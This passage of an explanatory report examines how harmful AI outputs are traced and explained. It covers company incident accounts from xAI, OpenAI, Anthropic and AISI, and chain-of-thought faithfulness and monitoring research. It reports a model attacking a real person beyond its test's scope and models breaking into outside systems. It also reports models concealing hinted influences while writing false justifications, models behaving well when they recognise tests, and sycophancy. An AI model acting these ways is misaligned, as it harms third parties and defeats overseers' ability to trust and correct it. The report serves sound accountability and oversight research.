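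The ranking was therefore informative, but the model was still badly misaligned. Training on a random 5% of the examples produced about the full effect. A developer would have to remove nearly all the bad advice, and a classifier that recognises bad advice may be more useful for that than a ranking of its influence.

The ranking also depended on the model. Filtering OLMo's training data with influence scores from Qwen or Llama models generally had a weaker effect. For career advice, the scores from two models were sometimes negatively correlated. A list of the worst examples for one company's model may therefore be a poor guide for another's.

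A developer also cannot rely on finding examples that look harmful. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* reports that seemingly harmless fine-tuning sets often contain examples that weaken a model's safety training and are hard to identify on the surface. A toxicity filter would miss these examples, as it would miss insecure code.

Developers also filter toxic text from pretraining data. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), a DeepMind paper, found that filtering and other simple methods lowered automatic toxicity scores. But they also made the models worse at predicting text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects, which toxicity filters tend to flag too often. After strong detoxification, human raters often disagreed with the high toxicity scores that remained, so the classifier was probably wrong about some of that text.

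*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) argues that some toxic training data can be useful. The researchers trained models with a billion weights on different mixtures of clean and toxic text. More toxic text made the models more toxic before steering, but it also made toxicity easier to separate from other concepts in the models' activations. Steering could then remove toxicity with less damage to general abilities. With steering, models trained on some toxic text balanced low toxicity and general ability better than models trained only on clean text.

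This depends on the company applying the steering. If it publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without steering, and the output will be more toxic than that of a model trained on clean text. The experiment also used models far smaller than commercial chatbots, so it doesn't establish how much toxic text a large model should be trained on.

Goodfire's results suggest a similar lesson for fine-tuning. The researchers also tried keeping the 30,000 suspect pairs but swapping their labels, so that the refusal became the preferred answer. Swapping reduced harmful answers by 78%, compared with 63% for removal, but made the model slightly worse at mathematics. With swapped labels, the model learns to avoid the harmful answers, whereas removing them only stops it from learning to imitate them. A developer who has traced a fault to bad labels should probably try correcting them before deleting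 the examples.

### Who can trace an output?

An outsider needs the full training data to run a text search. Gradient methods also require the model's weights, and confirming a result by retraining requires the developer's training procedure and a lot of computing power. Goodfire could do all this because the Allen Institute had published the data and several intermediate versions of OLMo 2.

Few providers publish this much. Liu and colleagues note that the training data of modern language models is often proprietary. A provider could run OLMoTrace on its own data and share the results, but a user or a court would have to trust that the search had covered all the data. A general summary of the data, like the one EU law requires, would not be enough to trace an output.

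Providers have some legitimate reasons for caution. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their tool could make copyrighted text, personal information and toxic material in the training data easier to find. A provider could reduce these risks by giving an independent auditor access to the data without publishing it. Until providers do so, someone like Jianghan cannot check whether an insult came from the training data.

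## What have companies' own accounts of harmful incidents shown?

Outsiders rarely have the data or model weights needed to trace a harmful output to its cause, so after an incident they mostly depend on the company's own account. xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic published such accounts in 2025 and 2026. The accounts differ in which part of the system the company blamed, what evidence it gave, and how much of the explanation outsiders could check.

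### An unauthorised change to Grok's prompt

Elon Musk's company xAI runs Grok, a chatbot that answers users publicly on Musk's social network, X. For several hours on May 14, 2025, Grok replied to unrelated questions with claims about the far-right conspiracy theory of a "white genocide" in South Africa. Someone who asked about a baseball player's salary got a discussion of violence against white farmers, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

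xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. It then said that an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt, made at about 3:15 that morning, had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI restored the old prompt. It also promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

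The system prompt was a likely cause, because the claims appeared suddenly in replies on all kinds of subjects and stopped within hours, and editing the prompt is the quickest way to change a chatbot's behaviour. But xAI did not say who had made the change, and someone deleted many of the replies. Grok gave one social scientist what it presented as the altered text, but this is weak evidence because chatbots often invent such text. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide* points to Musk, who has long promoted the same theory, but acknowledges that there is no proof. Outsiders could infer from the pattern of replies that the prompt had probably been changed, but they could not tell whether an employee had broken the rules or followed an order, which matters more for accountability.

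xAI had offered a similar explanation in February. Users reading Grok's prompt, which was already open to them, found an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". As Fortune (2025) reported, the xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin said that the company removed the line once people pointed it out, and that Musk was not involved. xAI blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. If both explanations are true, the February repair removed a bad line but left employees able to add another.

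A day after the "white genocide" replies, Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that the altered prompt might have caused this too, because it reportedly contained an instruction to be sceptical of "mainstream narratives". xAI had not said whether the two were connected.

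### The update that ran for 16 hours

On July 8, 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", sometimes without provocation from users. xAI paused Grok's replies that evening. The next day Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which put some of the blame on users. xAI apologised late on July 11 and gave a fuller explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length.

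According to xAI, the fault was in code "upstream" of the model, meaning software that prepares what the model reads. An update to this code went live at about 11 p.m. on July 7 and fed Grok outdated instructions for 16 hours. To find the harmful ones, xAI ran ablations, which remove one part of a system at a time to see whether the behaviour changes. It blamed three instructions: not to be "afraid to offend people who are politically correct", to reflect the "tone, context and language of the post" Grok was answering, and to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging. xAI said these instructions led Grok to put engaging the user above its values and to reinforce hate speech already in the thread.

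This explanation is much better than the one in May. It quotes the instructions and describes a mechanism, and an ablation is a sound way to find a cause. But xAI published no results from the experiments, such as how often Grok wrote antisemitic replies with and without each line.

xAI's explanation also covers only the prompt. An instruction to be blunt and match a user's tone does not mention Hitler, so the model must have learned to respond to it this way elsewhere, possibly from its training data. Alex Mahadevan, an AI expert at the Poynter Institute, told PolitiFact that xAI had trained Grok partly on X posts, many of which contain conspiracy theories. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* objects that xAI blamed the prompt and not the model, while publishing little about its training data or alignment methods. Outsiders could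 partly test xAI's explanation by giving the same three lines to other companies' models. If those models stayed civil, the prompt would be only part of the cause.

xAI removed the outdated code, restructured the system and published the new prompt. That prompt still told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported, and to assume that media sources were biased. Similar instructions had been in the public prompt before the incident. On July 8 itself, Fortune (2025) reported that users had noticed a shift to the right in Grok's answers, which one expert attributed to a change in the prompt. The antisemitic posts might therefore have come from the hidden old lines, the published new ones or a combination of the two. xAI's ablations could presumably have separated these possibilities, but only xAI saw the results.

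### What the published prompts let outsiders check

The New York Times used the published prompts to recreate earlier versions of Grok. Through xAI's programming interface, it asked the model 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, using system prompts from different dates. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that, with the May 16 prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the July 6 prompt, which told it to be politically incorrect, it answered that the left had been.

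By July 11, the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, mostly those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues (FlowingData, 2025). A business version of Grok that lacked these instructions gave much more neutral answers. This is good evidence that the prompts changed Grok's politics, because the reporters could vary the prompt and compare the answers instead of relying on xAI's description of what each change was for.

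However, a published prompt may not include every instruction the model receives. In May, xAI promised that the public could review "every prompt change", IT-Online reported. If xAI's July explanation is right, the three harmful instructions reached Grok through other software, so checking the prompt on GitHub might not have revealed them.

A company can also change a chatbot's behaviour without editing its prompt. In tests in April 2025, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder infers that xAI may also have used fine-tuning or adjusted the probabilities of certain outputs. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked for more transparency about such controls.

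When users asked Grok 4, a newer model, for its opinion on a controversial subject, it sometimes searched for Musk's opinion. SpaceDaily reported that when the news agency AFP asked whether people should colonise Mars, Grok's visible reasoning began with a look at Musk's latest posts on the subject. According to The Decoder, the system prompt contained no instruction to do this, so nobody could have found the fault by reading the prompt.

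xAI explained the fault on July 15, in a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). Asked what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but that xAI had built it, and so it looked up what the company or Musk had said. Asked for its surname, it also searched the web, because it had none, and found the viral "MechaHitler" meme. Publicity about the first incident had become retrieved text that caused a smaller version of it a week later.

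xAI again responded by changing the prompt. It added one line requiring answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok, and another instructing Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity. xAI later added "even when asked" to the second instruction, which suggests that the first wording had left a gap. Outsiders could follow these changes on GitHub and repeat the same questions, so they could check this account better than xAI's others. None of these changes covered images, and in January 2026 The New York Times (2026) reported estimates that Grok had posted millions of sexualised images on X.

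### OpenAI's two accounts of a flattering chatbot

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A chatbot that agrees with an angry or desperate person's plans can encourage serious harm, even though agreeing with people is not toxic in itself.

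In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The post named no specific change in training and mentioned no warnings before release. Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin". He much preferred the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, and compared it to a good postmortem of a service outage.

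In the second account, OpenAI blamed its reward signals, which rate each answer during reinforcement learning for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal rates an honest answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.6, so training favours honesty. Users prefer flattery, and their feedback rates the two answers 0.5 and 0.9. If user feedback now counts for 30% of the total, the ratings become

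- honest answer: 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.64
- flattering answer: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69

Training now favours flattery, although the main signal still prefers honesty.

OpenAI described this as an "early assessment". It gave no weights and did not report training a model without the new signal to see whether the sycophancy went away. So the cause it named was an informed guess that outsiders could not test.

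OpenAI's account of its decision to release the model is more useful. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. The company released it despite the testers' concerns and later called this "the wrong call". Bovens's definition of accountability requires an actor to explain its conduct, and OpenAI did so against its own interest by admitting that it had overruled a warning.

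Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. A rollback undoes everything in the update at once, so it works even if the company has misunderstood the cause, but its success does not show which of the changes was to blame.

OpenAI also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions. It planned an optional trial phase for some releases, and said it would announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI makes these announcements much more easily than whether it now listens to its testers.

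### A harmless habit that came back

A year later, OpenAI published a far better documented account of a trivial fault. Its models had started to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025.

The first clue came from usage data. "Nerdy", one of several ChatGPT personalities, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets.

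This did not explain why goblins also turned up in answers without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI tracked answers with and without the prompt during training and found that mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in both. It concluded that the habit had spread from answers with the prompt to those without it. The company had also reused some of the model's answers as fine-tuning examples, which probably reinforced the habit.

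OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data. But it had already begun training GPT-5.5, and goblins reappeared in that model's output. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt for Codex, its coding tool. Outsiders found the instruction before the company explained it. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, it appeared twice in the published prompt and barred GPT-5.5 from mentioning goblins, raccoons, pigeons and other creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

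The published prompt showed that OpenAI was suppressing a habit in its model, but finding the cause required the company's usage data and training records. The instruction left the habit in the model's weights, and OpenAI published a command for removing the instruction so that users could "let the creatures run free". If the habit had been racist abuse, anyone able to edit the prompt could have restored it the same way.

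### Replaying an incident with the facts changed

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was more independent of the provider when it investigated an incident in July 2026. During an AISI test of cybersecurity skills, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attacked a software maintainer who had nothing to do with the test. According to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the attack caused no real-world harm. The incident involved hacking rather than abusive text, but AISI's method would work for either.

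Mythos 5 had referred to its targets as "personas", so it may have attacked them because it took them for simulated characters. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model used to continue its task, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, then let the model carry on in a simulation with no internet access. In separate runs, they asked it directly about the maintainer and what the test allowed.

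With about four edits adding evidence that the victim was real, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. If the mistake about the target had caused the attack, these edits should also have made attacks rarer, but the model attacked in every run even with 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs.

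Järviniemi and colleagues propose instead that the model engaged in "motivated reasoning". When they asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than any other model they compared, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers suspect that its training rewarded finishing tasks too strongly. They call their evidence for this indirect because they had no information about how Anthropic had trained the model.

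It is also unclear whether Anthropic has fixed the fault. In 100 other simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted a similar attack in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and none for Opus 5.5. But the newer models recognised the scenarios as alignment tests much more often, which may be why they behaved well.

AISI had a stake in how the incident was explained. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that AISI had deliberately allowed internet access during the test, and that the model went beyond its limits in 9 of 43 runs. An account that covered only the model would have omitted AISI's decision to allow access, which made it possible for the model to reach real people. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators must also secure their tests. AISI and Anthropic shared findings but published separate analyses,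 and AISI gave the transcripts to METR, an independent evaluation organisation, for review.

### When the company holds the logs

AISI could replay the incident because it had run the test and kept the transcripts. In the other cases, the company whose conduct was in question held most of the evidence.

| Incident | What outsiders could check | What they had to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Grok, May 2025 | Replies that users had saved | Who changed the prompt, and what they added |
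| Grok, July 2025 | The posts and the published prompt | The faulty update and the results of the ablations |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | Visible searches and the new prompt lines | How common the fault was before and after the repair |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | ChatGPT's answers before and after the rollback | The reward signals, test results and testers' warnings |
| GPT-5.5 and goblins, 2026 | The instruction in the Codex prompt | Usage figures, reward signals and training data |

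A company's account is most credible when it contains embarrassing admissions, such as OpenAI's about its testers, because a company has little reason to invent them. The account also commits the company to a version of events and to promises, both of which journalists and regulators can check against what happens later. xAI's July explanation drew so much criticism partly because the company had promised in May to control changes to Grok's instructions.

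Claims that clear the company deserve more suspicion. Tencent said its logs showed that no human had typed Yuanbao's insults, and xAI said an unauthorised change had caused the May replies. Both claims may be true, but each company chose which records to mention. An accurate account can also leave out causes. xAI's July explanation may be correct about the three instructions and still omit what the model had learned in training.

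Even an honest company can miss incidents recorded in its own logs. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that a search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff noticed in August while gathering material for METR. The set contained a fourth incident, seven months old. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

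The omission came to light because Anthropic was preparing to show its records to METR. Their agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information with the investigators. The investigation was to run for eight weeks at first, and both parties would have to agree to extend it. METR had this access because Anthropic chose to grant it, and a user harmed by a chatbot has no comparable way to see the company's logs.

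## Does the explanation describe what the model did?

A user who can't see a company's logs can still ask the chatbot why it wrote something. Many chatbots also show a chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that the model writes before its answer. These are the explanations that most people see. The model produces both, so someone has to check whether they describe what it did.

### Why a convincing reason can be wrong

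A language model learns to write explanations from examples written by people, and further training favours explanations that raters or grading models score highly. Neither process normally compares an explanation with the model's internal computation, so a plausible but false explanation can receive the same reward as a true one.

Suppose a chatbot that moderates comments removes "My gay neighbours are loud" and explains that "loud" insults them. The explanation is plausible because human moderators give reasons like this, but the chatbot might have allowed the same comment about straight neighbours. Asking it whether it was biased may not help, since Qwen3-4B did badly when researchers asked it to pick out its own biased decisions.

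Written reasoning is potentially better evidence, because it comes before the answer and can affect it. For a prompt x, the model first writes reasoning r and then an answer a, with probabilities

p(r | x) and then p(a | x, r)

The second probability depends on both the reasoning and the prompt, so a group's name in the prompt can change the answer directly, even if the name never appears in the reasoning.

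### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In one simple case, researchers could compare a model's explanation with what they found inside it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how they identified features in Claude 3.5 Haiku and traced their influence on one another as the model produced an answer.

The model uses two paths at the same time to add 36 and 59. One estimates the sum roughly, and the other works out the last digit exactly. Since 6 and 9 make 15, the sum must end in 5. If the rough estimate is in the nineties, only 95 fits.

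When asked how it got 95, the model described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1. This method is correct, but the researchers found that the model had used a different one. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic. On this account, the model can give a false explanation without any attempt to deceive.

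The comparison depends on the accuracy of the tracing method. Anthropic says the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and that some of what it shows may come from the tools and not the model. The researchers may therefore have missed a carrying step. But the method passed a causal test similar to steering. The model was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and when the researchers replaced its "Texas" features with "California" ones, its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

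When the same model calculated the square root of 0.64, its features matched the steps it wrote down. For the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hinted number and wrote steps that led to it.

In 2025, tracing how a model processed a prompt of a few dozen words took several hours of human work. A company could not routinely check long, abusive conversations this way, so most tests of explanations look only at what the model writes.

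### Changing the stated reason

One such test changes the factor presented as decisive in an explanation and checks whether the answer changes too. *Position* (2026), a paper on making models more consistent, describes it as a test of written reasoning, but it works for any stated reason. In the moderation example, a tester could delete "loud", then restore it and replace "gay" with "straight". If the chatbot still removes the comment without "loud" but allows it with "straight", its decision depended on the word "gay" rather than on the reason it gave. AISI used the same logic when it replayed the Mythos 5 incident with different evidence about the victim.

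This test can underrate an explanation when either of two reasons would have been enough for the decision. If a comment contains two serious insults and the chatbot cites only one, deleting that one does not change the decision, even though the explanation was partly right.

Other tests change the written reasoning, or the knowledge behind it, rather than the prompt. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared several of these tests in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*.

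| What the researchers do | What should happen if the answer depends on the reasoning |
|---|---|
| Cut the reasoning short | The answer changes |
| Insert a mistake and let the model continue | The answer changes |
| Replace the reasoning with dots | The answer changes |
| Reword the first part and let the model continue | The answer stays the same |
| Train the model to forget the knowledge behind one step | The answer changes |

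For the first three tests, the score is the drop in the original answer's probability. If an answer has a probability of 0.9 with the full reasoning and 0.3 when dots replace the reasoning, the score is 0.6. On an easy question the score may be close to zero, because the model can answer without any written reasoning. In that case the reasoning did not produce the answer, even if every step is correct.

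### Planting a hint

In another kind of test, researchers add a hint to the prompt, check that it changed the answer, and then look for it in the model's reasoning. Turpin and colleagues made this approach well known in 2023. As Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026), they added suggestions from supposed experts, or example questions whose correct answers followed a pattern. These additions changed the models' answers but rarely appeared in the written reasoning.

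The models in that study wrote out reasoning when prompted to. Companies later trained "reasoning models" to do so at length, and Anthropic tested two of them in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). The researchers gave the models hints about the answers, which they compare to slipping a student a note with the answer before an exam. In some hints, they wrote that a Stanford professor favoured an answer. In others, they hid the answer in fake metadata or told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the answer.

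When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, Claude's rate was 41% and R1's was 19%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

To make a version of Claude rely more on its reasoning, Anthropic trained it on difficult mathematics and programming problems and rewarded correct answers. The model mentioned hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder set.

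In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to do this more than 99% of the time, but in most scenarios they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Instead, they often wrote false arguments for the wrong answer. Anthropic gives the example of a question about what increases the risk of cancer, where the hint points to fish and the model argues at length for fish. Rewards can also teach a chatbot harmful behaviour, such as flattering or provoking people, and its reasoning may not reveal that either.

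Anthropic acknowledges that the tests were contrived. Real users seldom include hints in multiple-choice questions, and the models could probably have answered these questions without written reasoning. On harder tasks, a model might have to write down what it is really doing. The results so far give little support for this, because both models mentioned hints less often on the harder questions.

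Young later tested 12 models with public weights and found rates between 39.7% and 89.9%. The models were least likely to mention a hint that appeared as their own earlier answer (35.5%). A keyword search found mentions of the hints in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a user who sees only the answer would miss most of these mentions.

Anthropic has said in its safety reports that its newer models hardly follow such hints any more, which would make the test uninformative. However, *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a replication that used an automated research system from Redwood Research, found that all 30 models tested still followed hints, though less often when the hint was wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models were among those that followed wrong hints most, and they rarely mentioned the hints. But OpenAI, Google and, for its newest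 models, Anthropic show only a summary of the reasoning, so outsiders can't tell whether the model failed to mention a hint or the summary left it out.

When models explain an answer afterwards, they also omit influences that come from their own written reasoning. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) planted sentences in that reasoning, such as "I should avoid Lincoln", and the answers changed accordingly. When the planted sentence was extreme, the three models disclosed its influence in only 1.0%, 5.1% and 17.9% of cases. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which models denied seeing any hints in a question while following one.

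### The tests disagree

The faithfulness figure for R1 depends on how it is measured, as well as on the model. Anthropic reports 39%, while Young's companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), reports 94.8% and 74.8%. Anthropic and Young used different prompts and versions of the model, but Young's two figures come from the same texts.

Young used three automatic graders on 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed a model's answer. A keyword search counted 74.4% as faithful, the same search combined with a panel of three language models counted 82.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4 alone counted 69.7%. The keyword search accepted any mention of the hint, whereas Sonnet had to decide whether the reasoning presented the hint as a reason for the answer. For hints in which someone suggests an answer, the combined method counted 97.3% as faithful and Sonnet 53.9%. Qwen3.5-27B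 ranked first of 12 models with the combined method and seventh with Sonnet.

The Redwood replication points to the same problem. On identical R1 transcripts, an older grader, Claude 3 Opus, gave a rate close to Anthropic's, while Claude Opus 4.8 gave a much higher one. The replication also found that R1 followed wrong hints far less often than Anthropic had reported, but could not explain why. The original percentages are therefore best treated as rough estimates. The finding that models omit influences is better supported, because even Young's most lenient method found no acknowledgement in about 1,800 of the 10,276 cases.

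Researchers also disagree about whether omitting a hint makes an explanation unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that such an explanation may only be incomplete, since no short text can list everything that affected a computation spread over a whole network. Their hint test labelled at least 80% of the reasoning texts from three small models unfaithful. Other tests, such as replacing the reasoning with dots, often showed that the same texts had affected the answer. In some models, more than half of the texts labelled unfaithful passed one of these tests.

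They also sampled the reasoning repeatedly. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned it was close to 90% for Google's Gemma 3 4B, but below 50% for the other two models. For hints in metadata or visual markers, more attempts hardly raised this chance.

The distinction between unfaithful and incomplete explanations is reasonable, but it matters less to a user whose comment a chatbot has removed. The user normally gets one explanation, not 16. If that explanation doesn't mention that the name of a group changed the decision, the user doesn't learn what they most need to know.

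If the tests measured the same quality, training a model on one should improve its results on the others. Sun and colleagues checked this with three small models and four of the tests that alter the reasoning. Training for one test improved the score on a different test in 45 of 72 comparisons on one set of questions and 51 of 72 on another. A company that reports progress on a single test may therefore have improved only what that test measures.

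A test can clearly separate two models and still rank them in the wrong order. One measure in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) did this, although the expected order was itself based on what the models mentioned in their reasoning.

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compared automatic methods for detecting unfaithful reasoning with people's labels. About 69% of the reasoning that people had labelled unfaithful led to wrong answers. On wrong answers, none of the purpose-built measures did detectably better than chance. A language model acting as judge scored 0.679 on wrong answers and 0.830 on correct ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Investigations of harmful output usually start with an answer that has gone wrong, so if this result carries over, these methods would be less reliable in the cases investigators most often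 need to check.

### When an imperfect explanation is good enough

An explanation can be useful without being fully faithful, provided people know how often it misleads them. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* argues that reading a model's reasoning can reveal misbehaviour far more effectively than looking only at its actions and answers. A related paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, scores this kind of monitoring by multiplying the share of bad cases the reader catches by the share of good cases it passes. The score measures whether the reasoning helps to predict behaviour, which is a lower standard than describing the computation correctly.

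Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations are harmful, and an automatic reader catches 80% of the harmful ones and correctly passes 99% of the rest. Its score is 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.79, and it flags 80 harmful conversations and 999 harmless ones. Staff can find 80 of the 100 harmful conversations by checking about 1% of the total. But about 93% of the flags are false alarms, so the company should not ban a user because of a single flag.

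Errors like these are acceptable when choosing which conversations to review, because a person checks the result. They are also acceptable when looking for possible causes. Visible reasoning revealed Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions and o3-mini's "bad boy persona", and such clues are valuable even if the reasoning leaves out other influences. A developer can also compare two versions of a model despite these errors, as long as the test and grader are the same and the differences are large.

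Inaccurate explanations matter much more when the decision is about a single case. If a court wants to know why a chatbot encouraged someone to harm themselves, or a user appeals against the removal of a comment, an average accuracy rate does not show whether the explanation in that case is accurate. The explanation should then be a lead that someone tests by changing the stated reason and running the same version of the model again.

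A model's reasoning is usually more informative when it mentions a bad motive than when it doesn't. A stated motive gives investigators something specific to test, while the hint experiments show that the absence of one is weak evidence that the model did nothing wrong. A company therefore shouldn't be able to clear itself by producing a transcript in which the model's reasoning looks harmless. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends reading the reasoning alongside other safety methods, because some misbehaviour will go unnoticed.

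A known error rate can also go out of date. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes from indirect measures that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems, including through visible reasoning, are weakening. An error rate measured on last year's model may therefore be too low for this year's. Winter's *Suspicious Minds* (2026) argues that AI that people cannot monitor undermines accountability.

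Sun warns that unfaithful explanations can hide a model's failures, and a company can make a biased system look fair by generating 16 explanations and publishing the most reassuring one.

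## Do explanations help people catch harmful outputs?

Even a faithful explanation is useful only if it improves people's decisions, so researchers have to test explanations with people. In a typical experiment, some participants see an AI system's verdicts with explanations, others see them without, and the researchers include some wrong verdicts. A good explanation leads people to reject more of the wrong verdicts while still accepting the right ones. Some explanations increase overreliance, the term researchers use for accepting wrong verdicts.

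### Professional moderators

Moderators at a large platform know its rules well, so an explanation may not teach them much. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, tested whether explanations could at least make them faster. Each of 25 experienced moderators from Snapchat judged 2,400 posts, 800 in each of three formats. One format showed only the post. Another added a generic explanation, which was the policy rule that the post supposedly broke, worded the same for every post that breaks it. The third added a structured explanation, which tagged words in the post itself. In "immigrants are parasites", for example, tags would mark "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

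The moderators spent an average of 18.14 seconds on each post. Structured explanations saved 1.34 seconds per post (7.4%) with no significant change in accuracy, while generic ones had no effect on speed. Over 800 posts, or about four hours of work, that saves 18 minutes. Nine moderators became significantly faster with structured explanations, three became slower, and the other 13 showed no significant change. The three who slowed down had all seen structured explanations first, so they may just have been getting used to unfamiliar posts.

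In a survey afterwards, 84% of the moderators preferred the structured explanations. 60% said they had used the structured explanations consistently, compared with 8% for the generic ones, which most moderators consulted only when in doubt.

These explanations were better than a real system would have provided. People wrote them, and 80% of the posts were hateful and came with a correct explanation. Calabrese and colleagues did not use explanations from the best published model for the task because it scored only 53% on a measure where 100% is perfect. Their result therefore estimates how much time good explanations can save. Bad explanations did little harm, at least for these moderators, whose accuracy did not change significantly on harmless posts or on hateful posts with a wrong explanation.

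Newer language models can write such explanations. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, recommends these explanations mainly for hard cases, where the intent or cultural context is unclear. It also suggests a model could pick out the relevant policy clauses for a moderator. But a policy clause on its own is similar to the generic explanation that made no difference at Snapchat. A platform should test model-written explanations on its own moderators before assuming they save time.

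### Lay reviewers

People without a moderator's training are easier to sway. In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) took 100 tweets from the HateXplain collection and used GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to generate two explanations for each, one for why it was hateful and one for why it was not. One tweet said that someone should ban the Nazis before worrying about the author's tweets. The first explanation was that the tweet was hateful because it played down Nazi ideology. The second, which was just as fluent, was that the tweet was harmless because it only made a suggestion.

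The researchers then asked 2,400 people in the United States to rate the tweets from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful). The table shows the average ratings for GPT-3's short explanations.

| Explanation shown | Tweets labelled normal | Tweets labelled hateful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Why the tweet is hateful | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| Why the tweet is not hateful | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Both, side by side | 3.14 | 3.97 |

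An argument for the wrong verdict moved the average rating by 0.4 to 0.5 points, whichever verdict was wrong. When people saw arguments for both verdicts, their ratings hardly changed.

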